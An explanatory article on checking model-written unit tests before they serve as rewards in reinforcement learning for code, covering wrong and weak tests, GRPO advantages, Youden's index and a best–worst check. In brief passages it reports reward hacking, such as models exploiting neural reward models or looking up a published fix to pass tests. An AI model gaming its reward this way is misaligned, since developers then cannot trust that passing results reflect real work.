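# Checking Model-Written Unit Tests Before Using Them as Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

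## Why models write the tests that train other models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by scoring its answers with a computer program and making high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI introduced the name in *Tulu 3* (2024). Until then, the usual scorer was a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. The researchers replaced it with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward if the answer passes a check and nothing if it fails. The method suits subjects in which a program can check answers. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final number with a known one, and in programming, it runs the model's code and compares the output with the expected output.

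Programming became one of the main uses of RLVR because running code takes little compute and leaves little room for opinion. But a run can only show whether a program's outputs match those specified beforehand as correct. For a growing share of training problems, another language model specifies those outputs, and its mistakes become part of the reward.

### The training loop

A step of RLVR for code begins with a problem statement that describes what a program must do. The model writes several programs for it. A sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm, runs each program on the problem's tests, and a rule turns the results into a reward. The simplest rule gives 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write programs like those that earned higher rewards, and the process repeats with new problems.

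Reinforcement learning can produce more answers than any team of reviewers could read, so the scoring has to be automated. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek described a run that sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or more than five million answers in mathematics, code and other subjects. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi reported a far bigger batch of 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts each, or about 25,000 attempts per step. DeepSeek also kept neural reward models out of its reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them in large-scale training, which left tests as the way to score code.

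A unit test is an input together with the output a correct program must give for it, and a test suite is all the unit tests used to judge solutions to one problem. A candidate solution is one program sampled from a model for that problem. An execution is one run of a candidate solution on a unit test. The results fill a pass matrix, which has a row for each solution and a column for each test, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this matrix B in *ACES*, where B<sub>ij</sub> is the result of solution i on test j. Filling the matrix for n solutions and m tests takes n × m executions.

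Take a problem that asks for the largest number in a list. Solution A works. Solution B keeps a running maximum but starts it at zero, so for a list of negative numbers it returns 0. A model has written three tests:

| | Test 1: [3, 1, 2] → 3 | Test 2: [−5, −2] → −2 | Test 3: [−4, −7] → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Solution B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Test 1 is correct but weak, since many wrong programs pass it. Test 2 catches the bug in B. Test 3 is wrong because the largest number in that list is −4, and its writer made the same mistake that is in B's code. Each solution therefore passes two of the three tests. If the reward requires passing every test, both solutions get nothing. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on synthetic contest problems, used the fraction of tests passed as the reward, which would give both solutions two thirds. Under either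 rule the two solutions get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the program that works.

### Why human-written tests run short

Programming contest sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder hold thousands of problems, each with a careful set of tests that the organisers use to judge entries, but most of these tests are secret. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, collected problems from 13 contest platforms and found that for most of them the human-written tests were proprietary and impossible to scrape. Anyone can submit a program to a site and get a verdict, as He and colleagues did to check their own tests, but this is far too slow to serve as a reward inside a training loop.

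DeepSeek also lacked the original tests for competition problems it gathered for *DeepSeek-R1*. For the fine-tuning data used before reinforcement learning, it collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, then prompted an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write programs that would generate new tests. Even when tests are public, they can miss errors. According to He and colleagues, 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a widely used public collection of programming problems, are wrong.

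Other problems are written by models, so they have no existing hidden tests. Wu and colleagues argue that the stock of real contest problems is finite and that training projects have already used much of it, so they had models write the problems, the solutions and the tests. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a similar approach to preparing training data, in which a model wrote problems based on ideas from computer science papers, then problems based on a list of 1,000 algorithms, and then merged pairs of problems into harder ones.

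Many projects mix existing tests with model-written ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute, used the existing test cases for two of its coding datasets and put the rest through a synthetic pipeline. The shortage of tests is worse outside programming contests, because ordinary software requests seldom come with tests that match them. For MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi collected real development requests from its employees and had AI agents write tests so that solutions could be scored automatically. People could be paid to write such tests, but *Code-A1* (2026) cites high cost and poor scaling as the reasons developers have handed the job to models.

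### The oracle problem

*LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), divides an executable test into a setup, an input and an oracle, which is whatever determines if the resulting behaviour is acceptable. A test for a contest-style problem needs hardly any setup, and its oracle is usually just the expected output.

Long before language models, software engineers knew the oracle problem, which is the difficulty of telling a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. Their survey notes that researchers had been automating the generation of test inputs for nearly four decades, with major advances, but that none of those advances provided a way to check the outputs. Where no automatic oracle existed,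 a person had to judge whether the output was correct.

Any list of numbers will do as the input for a first test, but an input that exposes a subtle fault takes thought. He and colleagues give the example of a problem about trees, which are branching data structures: add up the distances from every node to the root. A naive program walks from each node up to the root and sums as it goes. Random trees are shallow, so the program finishes quickly on random tests. It fails only on a large tree that is one long chain, because the work then grows with the square of the number of nodes. A model is unlikely to write out a valid chain of that size without a mistake, but it can write a few lines of code that print one. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes both writing tests directly and using generator programs for inputs.

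However, a generator program does not determine the right answer, which has to come from something that can solve the problem, at least for the given input.

A model can write a test by simply stating the expected output for an input. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that tests from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model released in 2024, were right 72.8% of the time on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and 20.7% of the time on Codeforces problems. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can often work out one input and its output without having an algorithm for the whole problem. The Codeforces results support this, since only 7.3% of the same model's programs were correct. On MBPP, 76.3% of its programs were correct, so the model was better at tests than at solutions only on the harder problems, where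 about four in five of its tests were wrong. A larger model does not necessarily write reliable tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 54–73% of the tests from a Qwen3 coding model with 480 billion parameters were valid on LBPP, a set of 161 hand-made Python problems.

A reference solution, a program known or assumed to be correct, can compute the output instead. He et al. ran up to eight human-written programs per problem and accepted the outputs when two programs agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. Where no human solution exists, developers often use a stronger model's solution, as *Code-A1* describes. *EvolveCoder* (2026) reports that the developers of KodCode, a synthetic dataset, had GPT-4o write both the solutions and the tests, then verified them against each other.

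Another way to get the expected output is to run several solutions on the input and take the most common result. With eight solutions, Wu and colleagues got the right output 94.7% of the time on TACO, a dataset of existing programming problems. In a human audit of 150 of their own synthetic problems, the figure was 87.3%. This method fails when the programs share a mistake. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Confidence-Gated Transductive Test Generation for Code Reranking* that involves Eulerian numbers, a sequence from combinatorics. The programs' most common output for an edge-case input was 1, but the correct answer was 0.

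### Accepting the right programs and rejecting the wrong ones

A good test suite accepts every correct program and rejects every wrong one. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because an empty suite accepts every program and a suite that requires an impossible output rejects every program.

A test suite produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong solution and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, explains that in training, false positives reinforce incorrect behaviour and false negatives penalise correct behaviour. The team counts reward hacking, where a model gets its reward by a trick such as looking up the published fix, as a special kind of false positive.

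A test can accept a wrong program or reject a correct one even when it contains no calculation error. Liang and colleagues imagine a function that must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test that checks only the sorted result accepts a program that also scrambles the original. Another test might reject a correct program because it requires tied items to appear in a particular order, which the problem never specified. In practice, many problems allow more than one correct output. He and colleagues found that 25.4% of the problems in their dataset needed a special function to compare outputs, because a plain text comparison would have rejected some correct answers.

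This literature uses "sound" in two nearly opposite senses. In the older usage, Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, which rules out false positives, and complete if it accepts everything correct, which rules out false negatives. They add that oracles cannot in general be both. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) instead calls a test sound if its expected output matches that of a ground-truth solution, which protects against false negatives.

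Wang and colleagues' case for model-written tests relies on an old intuition in computing that checking a solution is easier than finding one. The Qwen Team argues that for today's coding agents, reliable checking is now the harder job. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks. Wang and colleagues are talking about a single input and output for a well-defined problem. The Qwen Team is talking about judging a whole piece of software, where the instructions leave much unspecified and the model under training keeps getting better at finding what the tests miss. A test suite for a contest problem falls somewhere between the two, since each test may be easy to write, but writing a full set that catches every wrong program may be harder than solving the problem.

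### Which came first, the test or the solution

The obvious way to check a test is to run a correct solution on it, but finding that solution usually involves running candidates on good tests. When a model has written both the solutions and the tests, there is no known correct solution or good test to start from. Sun and colleagues focus on this circular dependency.

The small matrix above shows that the checking can be completely circular. Without the test inputs, its six ones and zeros fit equally well with A being correct and Test 3 wrong, or with B being correct and Test 2 wrong. A person who reads the problem can tell which in seconds, but can't do this for harder problems with inputs of a hundred thousand items.

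Separating the test writer from the solution writer only partly prevents shared errors. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), a study of programs for industrial controllers, the same model wrote tests and code in separate contexts; the researchers fixed the tests first and hid them from the code-writing stage. This prevents either side from copying the other, but the model can still misread the requirement the same way twice, so that wrong code passes a wrong test. Taking expected outputs from the program under test is worse. Taherkhani and colleagues warn that the program's bugs then become the standard of correctness.

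Checking generated tests against a trusted outside source avoids this circularity. DeepSeek had contest submissions already marked correct or incorrect, so it could use the correct ones to discard generated tests with wrong outputs, then select from the rest the tests that caught the incorrect ones. Synthetic problems have no such submissions. A stronger model's solution can replace them, but this requires trusting the stronger model.

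Without a trusted solution, the remaining evidence is the pattern of agreement in the pass matrix, and its usefulness depends on how the errors are distributed. If the example gains a fourth test, [−1] → −1, Solution A leads by three passes to two. But if the fourth test is instead [−9] → 0, written by a model that repeats the mistake of starting the maximum at zero, Solution B leads three to two.

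## How wrong and weak tests distort the reward

When a suite scores a broken program as highly as a working one, the damage depends on what the training algorithm does with the scores. A standard algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. GRPO has no absolute standard for a good score. It samples a group of programs for one problem and compares each program's reward with those of the rest of the group. The result of the comparison is the program's advantage:

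advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Each program's advantage is measured relative to its group, so a wrong verdict on one program changes the advantage of every other program in the group.

### One group of eight programs

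Suppose a model writes eight programs for a problem and two of them are correct. An accurate test suite gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for the correct programs and −0.58 for the wrong ones.

Now suppose the suite is weak and three of the wrong programs also pass. The average rises to 0.625 and the standard deviation to 0.48. Passing programs get an advantage of about +0.77 and failing ones about −1.29. Three of the five programs that training reinforces are wrong, and the two correct ones get less than half the advantage they would get with an accurate suite.

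A wrong test can do more harm than a weak one. Suppose its expected output is based on the same mistake those three wrong programs make, such as starting a running maximum at zero, and no other test catches the mistake. The suite then rejects both correct programs and passes the three wrong ones.

| Suite | Two correct programs | Three wrong programs that share a mistake | Three other wrong programs |
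|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Weak | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| With a wrong test | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

In the last row, training lowers the probability of correct code as much as that of incorrect code. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which trained models on mathematics and code, suggests that false negatives make a model discard correct algorithms for some problems.

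### The index J

A suite's true positive rate is the share of correct programs for a problem that pass, and its false positive rate is the share of wrong programs that pass. J, or Youden's index, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect suite, 0 for one that passes correct and wrong programs equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong programs more often. In the example, J is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the weak suite and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for the suite with the wrong test. For a single test, the same difference is called the test's discriminative power.

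*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in GRPO the advantage of a correct program exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, the six wrong programs have an average advantage of −0.26 under the weak suite, which is 1.03 below that of the correct ones and matches J/σ = 0.5/0.48. So although most of the reinforced programs are wrong, training still makes wrong programs less likely overall.

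Let p be the probability that the model writes a wrong program for a given problem. In the simplest version of the theory, with one kind of correct program and one kind of wrong program, p changes over training time t as follows:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Every other term on the right is positive or zero, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the model learns. If J is zero, training doesn't push p in either direction. If J is below zero, p rises towards 1 and further training makes the model worse. Errors that leave J positive slow the learning but don't change where it ends. The researchers estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. The formula also shows that a model that never writes a correct program (p = 1) can't improve even with perfect tests, because there are no correct programs to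 reinforce.

Rad and colleagues tested this on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt before training. The model trained on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, with eight programs per problem. The researchers treated the existing tests' verdicts as the truth, flipped them at random at chosen rates, and ran each setting five times. Their false negative rate is the share of correct programs marked wrong after the flips.

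| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts. The model's ability barely changed at J = 0, and the model lost almost all of it at J = −0.1. The length limit may explain part of that loss, because a deteriorating model can write answers that exceed the limit, and these scored zero even if they were on the way to being correct.

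The results are less informative about where training ends. All the noisy runs finished below the clean one, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether those runs would have caught up after 1,410 steps. Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. With this penalty, the theory predicts that p settles at an intermediate value that depends on J. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that longer training alone does not necessarily close the gap when the penalty is used.

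J also doesn't account for the difference between the two settings where it equals 0.3, in which false positives did more harm than false negatives. The σ in the formula may explain this difference. For a model that is right about one time in eight, σ is about 0.19 in the false-negative setting and 0.44 in the false-positive setting, and dividing by the smaller σ gives a stronger push towards correct code. With only eight programs per group, the real difference is smaller because many groups contain no pass. Rad and colleagues instead relate the result to the theory's long-run rates, but those rates imply the opposite result, since p eventually shrinks faster when there are no false negatives.

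### All tests or a fraction of them

J describes a test suite that gives one verdict per program. The all-pass rule does this by rewarding only programs that pass every test. *ACECODER* (2025), which trained on synthesised tests, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) both used this rule.

Under the all-pass rule, a single test with an incorrect expected output rejects every correct program. If each test independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the probability that a suite contains no wrong tests is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or 0.67, for 20 tests and 0.36 for 50.

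But short suites let more wrong programs through. Suppose each correct test has a one in ten chance of catching a given wrong program, and a wrong test fails every program. About 8% of wrong programs pass 20 tests, and only about 0.2% pass 50. Adding tests therefore lowers false positives and raises false negatives. With these invented numbers, J averaged over many problems peaks at about 0.59 with 17 tests and drops to 0.36 with 50. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely in practice. Wang and colleagues' test writer was far less accurate on Codeforces problems than on short exercises, which suggests that wrong tests cluster on hard problems. If so, more suites have no wrong tests than the calculation implies, and the faulty suites have several each.

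*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports the same trade-off with real generated tests. On one problem, the new tests cut false positives from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the pass rate of solutions labelled correct fell from 100% to 80.52%. Manual inspection suggested that some of this loss was acceptable because the original tests had missed many of the problem's subtleties, although the labels alone showed no improvement. On another problem, the pass rate fell by 7.33 percentage points because a valid test exposed real bugs in solutions labelled correct. On two others, the generated tests used inputs outside the problem's specification and failed correct code. A fall in the pass rate of solutions labelled correct can therefore mean that either the tests or the labels are wrong.

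The main alternative to the all-pass rule is the fractional reward, the share of tests that a program passes. With one wrong test in 20, a correct program gets 0.95 instead of 0. This helps if the rest of the group scores much lower, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the benefit. If three programs share the wrong test's mistake and score 1.00 while the other five, including the correct ones, score 0.95, the advantages are +1.29 and −0.77, the same as under the all-pass rule.

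Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the all-pass and fractional rewards on three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, sampling 16 programs per problem. With GRPO, the models trained on the all-pass reward solved 40.6%, 46.4% and 22.9% of test problems at the first attempt, and those trained on the fractional reward solved 40.9%, 44.2% and 22.8%. With 16 attempts per problem, all three models solved about two percentage points more when trained on the all-pass reward. The fractional reward sped up early training in the main experiment, but its lead faded.

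A program can pass most tests without being close to correct. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, and it could get a larger advantage than a program with a better approach but a bug. For 392 problems where no program in the group passed every test, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failures into programs that a small patch could fix and programs with a fundamentally unhelpful approach. Both kinds appeared for 318 problems. For 36.5% of those, the best-scoring unhelpful program passed more tests than the best fixable one. For 57.4% of all 392, GRPO would have made an unhelpful program more likely and a fixable one less likely.

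These experiments used established benchmark problems, so they don't measure how the two rewards compare on suites that contain wrong tests, where the fractional reward could help most. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* combines the two rewards because some flawed tests get through its filters. A program gets 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the fraction passed. A correct program that fails one wrong test in 20 gets 0.095, more than most other programs that fail a test but far less than any program that passes the whole suite.

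### Groups with no signal

If every program in a group gets the same reward, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The group uses as much computing power as any other but leaves the model unchanged. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide, explains that with an all-pass reward, the model learns only from groups in which some programs pass and others fail.

Groups in which every program passes or every program fails are common even with sound scoring. If each program passes independently with probability q, all G programs in a group get the same result with probability q<sup>G</sup> + (1 − q)<sup>G</sup>. For groups of eight, that is under 1% when q is 0.5 but 66% when q is 0.05. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 800 groups of four answers, logged while training a model on school mathematics. In 69% of the groups, all four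 answers got the same score and so gave no training signal. In most of these, every answer was wrong.

Bad tests push q towards its extremes. A very weak suite passes nearly every solution, so the problem looks easy from the rewards alone. A suite with an impossible test fails every solution, so the problem looks hard.

A test suite that rejects only some correct solutions is harder to notice than one that rejects them all, because training on it still produces a signal. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) makes this distinction for tasks in which a model fixes bugs in existing software. Tests that reject every reasonable fix waste compute, while tests that reject only some make training favour the fixes that happen to match them. For example, the tests may require the exact wording of an error message that the task description never gave.

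Nie and colleagues found that doubling the group size from four to eight raised final accuracy from 28.4% to 81.7%. But larger groups don't help when a test is impossible to pass, since the extra programs fail it too. Dynamic sampling replaces groups whose programs all pass or all fail with newly sampled ones. This drops problems whose suites reject every program, but keeps those whose suites reject only the correct ones. Nie and colleagues' remedy is to replace the group average with a fixed reference, so that every pass gets +1 and every failure gets −1. This reached 73.8% with groups of four, but if a wrong test fails all four programs, each gets −1, including any that are correct.

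### Random and persistent errors

In Rad and colleagues' experiment, every verdict had a fixed chance of flipping regardless of the program, so the same wrong program might pass at one step and fail at the next. Unit tests seldom make random errors like these. A program that runs close to the time limit may pass on one run and fail on another, but most programs get the same result every time. If a weak suite accepts a wrong program once, it will accept it whenever the model writes it again. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, calls such errors persistent and points out that, unlike random errors, they do not average out over training.

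The weak suite in the example passes three of the six wrong programs. If the error is random, a different three pass each time, so every kind of wrong program has an average advantage of −0.26 and the model gradually stops writing them. If the error is persistent, the same three get an advantage of +0.77 every time, the same as the correct programs, and the model stops writing only the other three. Eventually every program it writes passes, so the advantages are all zero and learning stops, even though some of the programs are still wrong.

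J changes during training. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0 once the failing programs are gone, because all the remaining wrong ones pass. A value measured before training therefore describes the suite only for the programs the model wrote at that point. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) saw this drift in arithmetic tasks, where one verifier's false positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. They use "systematic" for errors that depend on the problem and the answer.

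Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that when there are several kinds of correct program, the kind that is most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. A wrong program that the tests consistently accept earns the same reward as a correct one. By the same mathematics, it could therefore take over, rather than remain part of a mixture, if it starts out more common than the correct programs.

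The effect of test errors depends on how they fall within a group, as well as on whether they vary over time. A wrong test is wrong for all eight programs, so it corrupts a whole column of the pass matrix. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compares two patterns of group-wide error. In the first, a fault reverses every verdict in a group with probability 0.1, so the advantages are right 90% of the time and reversed 10% of the time. In the second, one fault rejects all the correct programs with probability 0.1, and another independently accepts all the wrong ones with probability 0.1. The advantages are then right 81% of the time, reversed 1% of the time and zero otherwise. Both cases have the same error rates and, on average, the same push towards correct code, but the second has far fewer reversals and many more groups with no signal. In the paper's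 experiments, training tolerated moderate noise, but the faults were redrawn each time a problem came up, so the results do not cover persistent faults.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that errors cluster within real groups, though differences in problem difficulty may explain some of this. It argues that a correction based only on a verifier's overall error rates may therefore be incomplete.

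Persistent false negatives leave the model more ways to learn to write correct programs than persistent false positives do. If a suite rejects correct programs that order tied items in a particular way, the model can learn to order them differently and still be correct. Egashira and colleagues found that avoidable false negatives like these mostly delayed learning. But if a test's expected output is incorrect, no correct program can pass under the all-pass rule, so the model can't avoid the false negative by writing a different correct program.

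## Checking that the best solution beats the worst

Tests for the same problem should broadly agree about which programs are better. If some of the tests rank one program highest and another lowest, the first should also do better than the second on the remaining tests. The best–worst check looks for contradictions in this easy comparison. It uses only the pass matrix, so it needs no reference solution or human labels.

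For one problem, the procedure is:

1. Sample several candidate solutions and run each of them on every test.
2. Split the tests at random into ranking tests and held-out tests.
3. Rank the solutions by how many ranking tests they pass.
4. Count how many held-out tests the top and bottom solutions pass.
5. Pass the suite if the top solution passes more held-out tests than the bottom one, fail it if the top solution passes fewer, and record a tie if the counts are equal.

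Holding out one test at a time shows which test is at fault, whereas splitting the tests in half only evaluates the whole suite.

The check combines parts of several published methods and has no standard name. Du, Li and colleagues (2026) use the most similar rule in *Powering Verifiable Learning via Automated Evolutionary Data Synthesis*. They search for a good filtering strategy, a short program that uses a pass matrix to rank the solutions and the tests. To score a strategy, they apply it to problems that already have human-written tests. The test it ranks highest must give the same verdict as the human-written tests on both the best-ranked and the worst-ranked solution. This rule compares the same two solutions as the best–worst check, but it needs labelled problems and judges a strategy instead of a single suite. Where there are no human-written tests, held-out tests have to replace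 them.

### Why the ranking needs separate tests

If the same tests both rank the solutions and check the ranking, every suite will pass the check, even one whose results are random. The top solution is by definition the one that passed the most tests, so it can't have passed fewer than the bottom one.

Judging a single test raises the same problem. If the test counts towards the ranking, passing it moves a solution up, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. Even if the test's results are random, the solutions that pass will score one point higher on average than those that fail, because the test itself adds that point.

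*EvoSyn* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of Du and colleagues' work, includes the code of several strategies that the search found. Some subtract this point before comparing solutions, but the highest-scoring one doesn't. This has little effect on how tests rank against each other, because the extra point raises nearly every test's lead by the same amount. It matters more for deciding whether a test is misleading, because an apparent lead of half a point is really a deficit of half a point.

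Holding tests out ensures that no test is used both to rank the solutions and to check the ranking, but it doesn't make the two sets of tests independent. The same model usually writes both sets and may make the same mistake in each.

### Six programs and six tests

Take a problem that asks for the second-largest distinct integer in a list, or None if there isn't one. A model has written six programs and six tests:

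| Solution | T1: [3, 1, 2] → 2 | T2: [5, 5, 4] → 4 | T3: [−1, −2, −3] → −2 | T4: [7] → None | T5: [9, 9, 8] → 9 | T6: [1, 2] → 1 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| S2: correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| S3: counts duplicates separately | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| S4: crashes if there is no second value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| S5: returns the maximum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
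| S6: starts its running maxima at 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

T5 is wrong because the second-largest distinct value in that list is 8. Its writer counted the two nines separately, as S3 does, so S3 ties for first place with the two correct programs. No program gets a reward under the all-pass rule, so the model would learn nothing from a group like this.

Whether a half split reveals the problem depends on which tests are used for ranking. Ranking the solutions by T1, T2 and T4 puts S1 and S2 first with three passes each and S5 last with none. On the held-out tests, S1 and S2 each pass two and S5 passes one, so the suite passes the check. Ranking by T3, T4 and T5 instead puts S3 first and S6 last. S6 passes all three held-out tests and S3 passes only two, so the same suite fails the check.

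Holding out one test at a time gives a clearer picture:

| Held-out test | Best by the other five | Worst by the other five | Result on the held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | S1, S2, S3 | S5 | Best pass, worst fails |
| T2 | S3 | S5 | Both fail |
| T3 | S1, S2, S3 | S5 | Best pass, worst fails |
| T4 | S1, S2, S3, S4 | S5 | Three of the four best pass, worst fails |
| T5 | S1, S2 | S5 | Best fail, worst passes |
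| T6 | S1, S2, S3 | S5 | Best pass, worst fails |

Only T5 reverses the order, so we remove it. T2 also fails to separate the best program from the worst, but this is because T5 affects the ranking. With T5 included, S3 ranks first on the other tests, and T2 is the one test that catches S3's bug. After we remove T5, there is a three-way tie for first between S1, S2 and S3 when T2 is held out. Two of these three pass T2 and the worst program, S5, fails it, so the best programs now do better on T2 than the worst.

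It is therefore safer to remove one test at a time and recalculate after each removal. Dropping T2 and T5 together would leave a suite that accepts S3. Dropping only T5 leaves a five-test suite that accepts both correct programs and rejects every wrong one, which brings J to 1 on these six programs.

### Top-1 and Bottom-1 accuracy

If the true order of the solutions is known, the check can measure how well a model writes tests. In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this from the extended versions of MBPP and HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python functions that a model completes from their descriptions. The extended sets have an average of 108.5 existing tests per problem for MBPP and 764.1 for HumanEval. A program's true score is the fraction of these tests that it passes.

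For each problem, the researchers had GPT-4o write correct solutions and deliberately flawed ones, then chose five with scores as close as possible to 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The model under evaluation writes ten tests from the problem description, without seeing any solution. The five programs are then ranked again by the share of these tests they pass. Top-1 accuracy is how often the truly best program ranks first, and Bottom-1 accuracy is how often the truly worst one ranks last. Ties earn partial credit, so if the best program shares first place with one other, it counts as half. An uninformative suite would score 20% on both measures.

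Ficek and colleagues also evaluated reward models, which score programs without running them. The table shows some of their results in per cent.

| Model | HumanEval Top-1 | HumanEval Bottom-1 | MBPP Top-1 | MBPP Bottom-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Writing tests* | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 60.4 | 48.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 76.8 | 76.4 | 70.8 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 79.1 | 80.7 | 68.5 | 73.9 |
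| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.8 | 81.4 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| o3-mini | 88.2 | 84.0 | 79.9 | 80.1 |
| *Reward models* | | | | |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 77.4 | 53.5 | 74.9 | 39.2 |
| Nemotron4-340B-Reward | 76.2 | 59.2 | 75.1 | 46.0 |

The two reward models identify the best program about as often as GPT-4o's tests do, but they are much worse at identifying the worst one. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a functionally wrong program can still have real qualities that a reward model detects. A reward model is therefore a poor choice for picking the worst solution in a best–worst check, even if it usually picks the best one correctly.

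A Top-1 error is less serious than a failed best–worst check, because tests that put the second-best program first probably still rank the best program above the worst. The same suites would therefore pass a best–worst check at a higher rate than the Top-1 percentages in the table. The benchmark is also easier than practice in one respect, because the researchers chose five programs with widely spaced scores. The true scores of the best and worst programs differ by at least 0.5 on every problem and by 0.9 or more on most. Programs sampled from one model during training can be much more alike.

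All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and the newest results on the benchmark come from an even older one, Llama-3.1-8B. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ways of working out the expected outputs for a fixed set of test inputs. When the model reasoned its way to each output, Top-1 accuracy was 42.5% on HumanEval and 42.0% on MBPP. Taking the most common output of several sampled programs raised both figures to 59.8%. Lee and colleagues' own method uses the most common output if at least 80% of the programs agree on it. Otherwise, the model writes new programs for that input, and the method uses their most common output. This raised Top-1 accuracy to 62.5% and 61.6%, with Bottom-1 accuracy of 66.7% and 58.7%. Because the test inputs never changed, the gain of about 20 percentage points over reasoning alone came entirely from better expected outputs.

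Du and colleagues got less favourable results from their labelled check on harder problems. They used LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest-style problems, and sampled 16 solutions and 16 candidate test suites for each problem. The check required matching verdicts on the best and worst solutions, and a top-ranked solution that passed the human tests. Their starting strategy ranked solutions higher when they passed more suites, and suites higher when more solutions passed them. It met both requirements on 48.2% of the labelled problems. After up to 20 rounds in which a model rewrote the strategy, the best version met them on 58.9%.

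This strategy improved training despite its imperfections. Du and colleagues used it to choose a test suite for each of 231 model-written problems, then compared training on those suites with training on suites chosen at random for the same problems. After training with GRPO, Qwen3-8B solved 24.8% of LiveCodeBench problems with the chosen suites and 21.1% with the random ones, up from 16.5% before training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 15.7% and 11.1%, up from 1.6%. The comparison supports the strategy as a whole, and the best–worst rule was only one of the two criteria used to select that strategy.

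### Choosing the best and worst pairs for training

*DSTC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the best and worst solutions for a different purpose, to train models by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO needs pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid. Human labels for such pairs are expensive, so *DSTC* selected the pairs from programs and tests that the model wrote itself.

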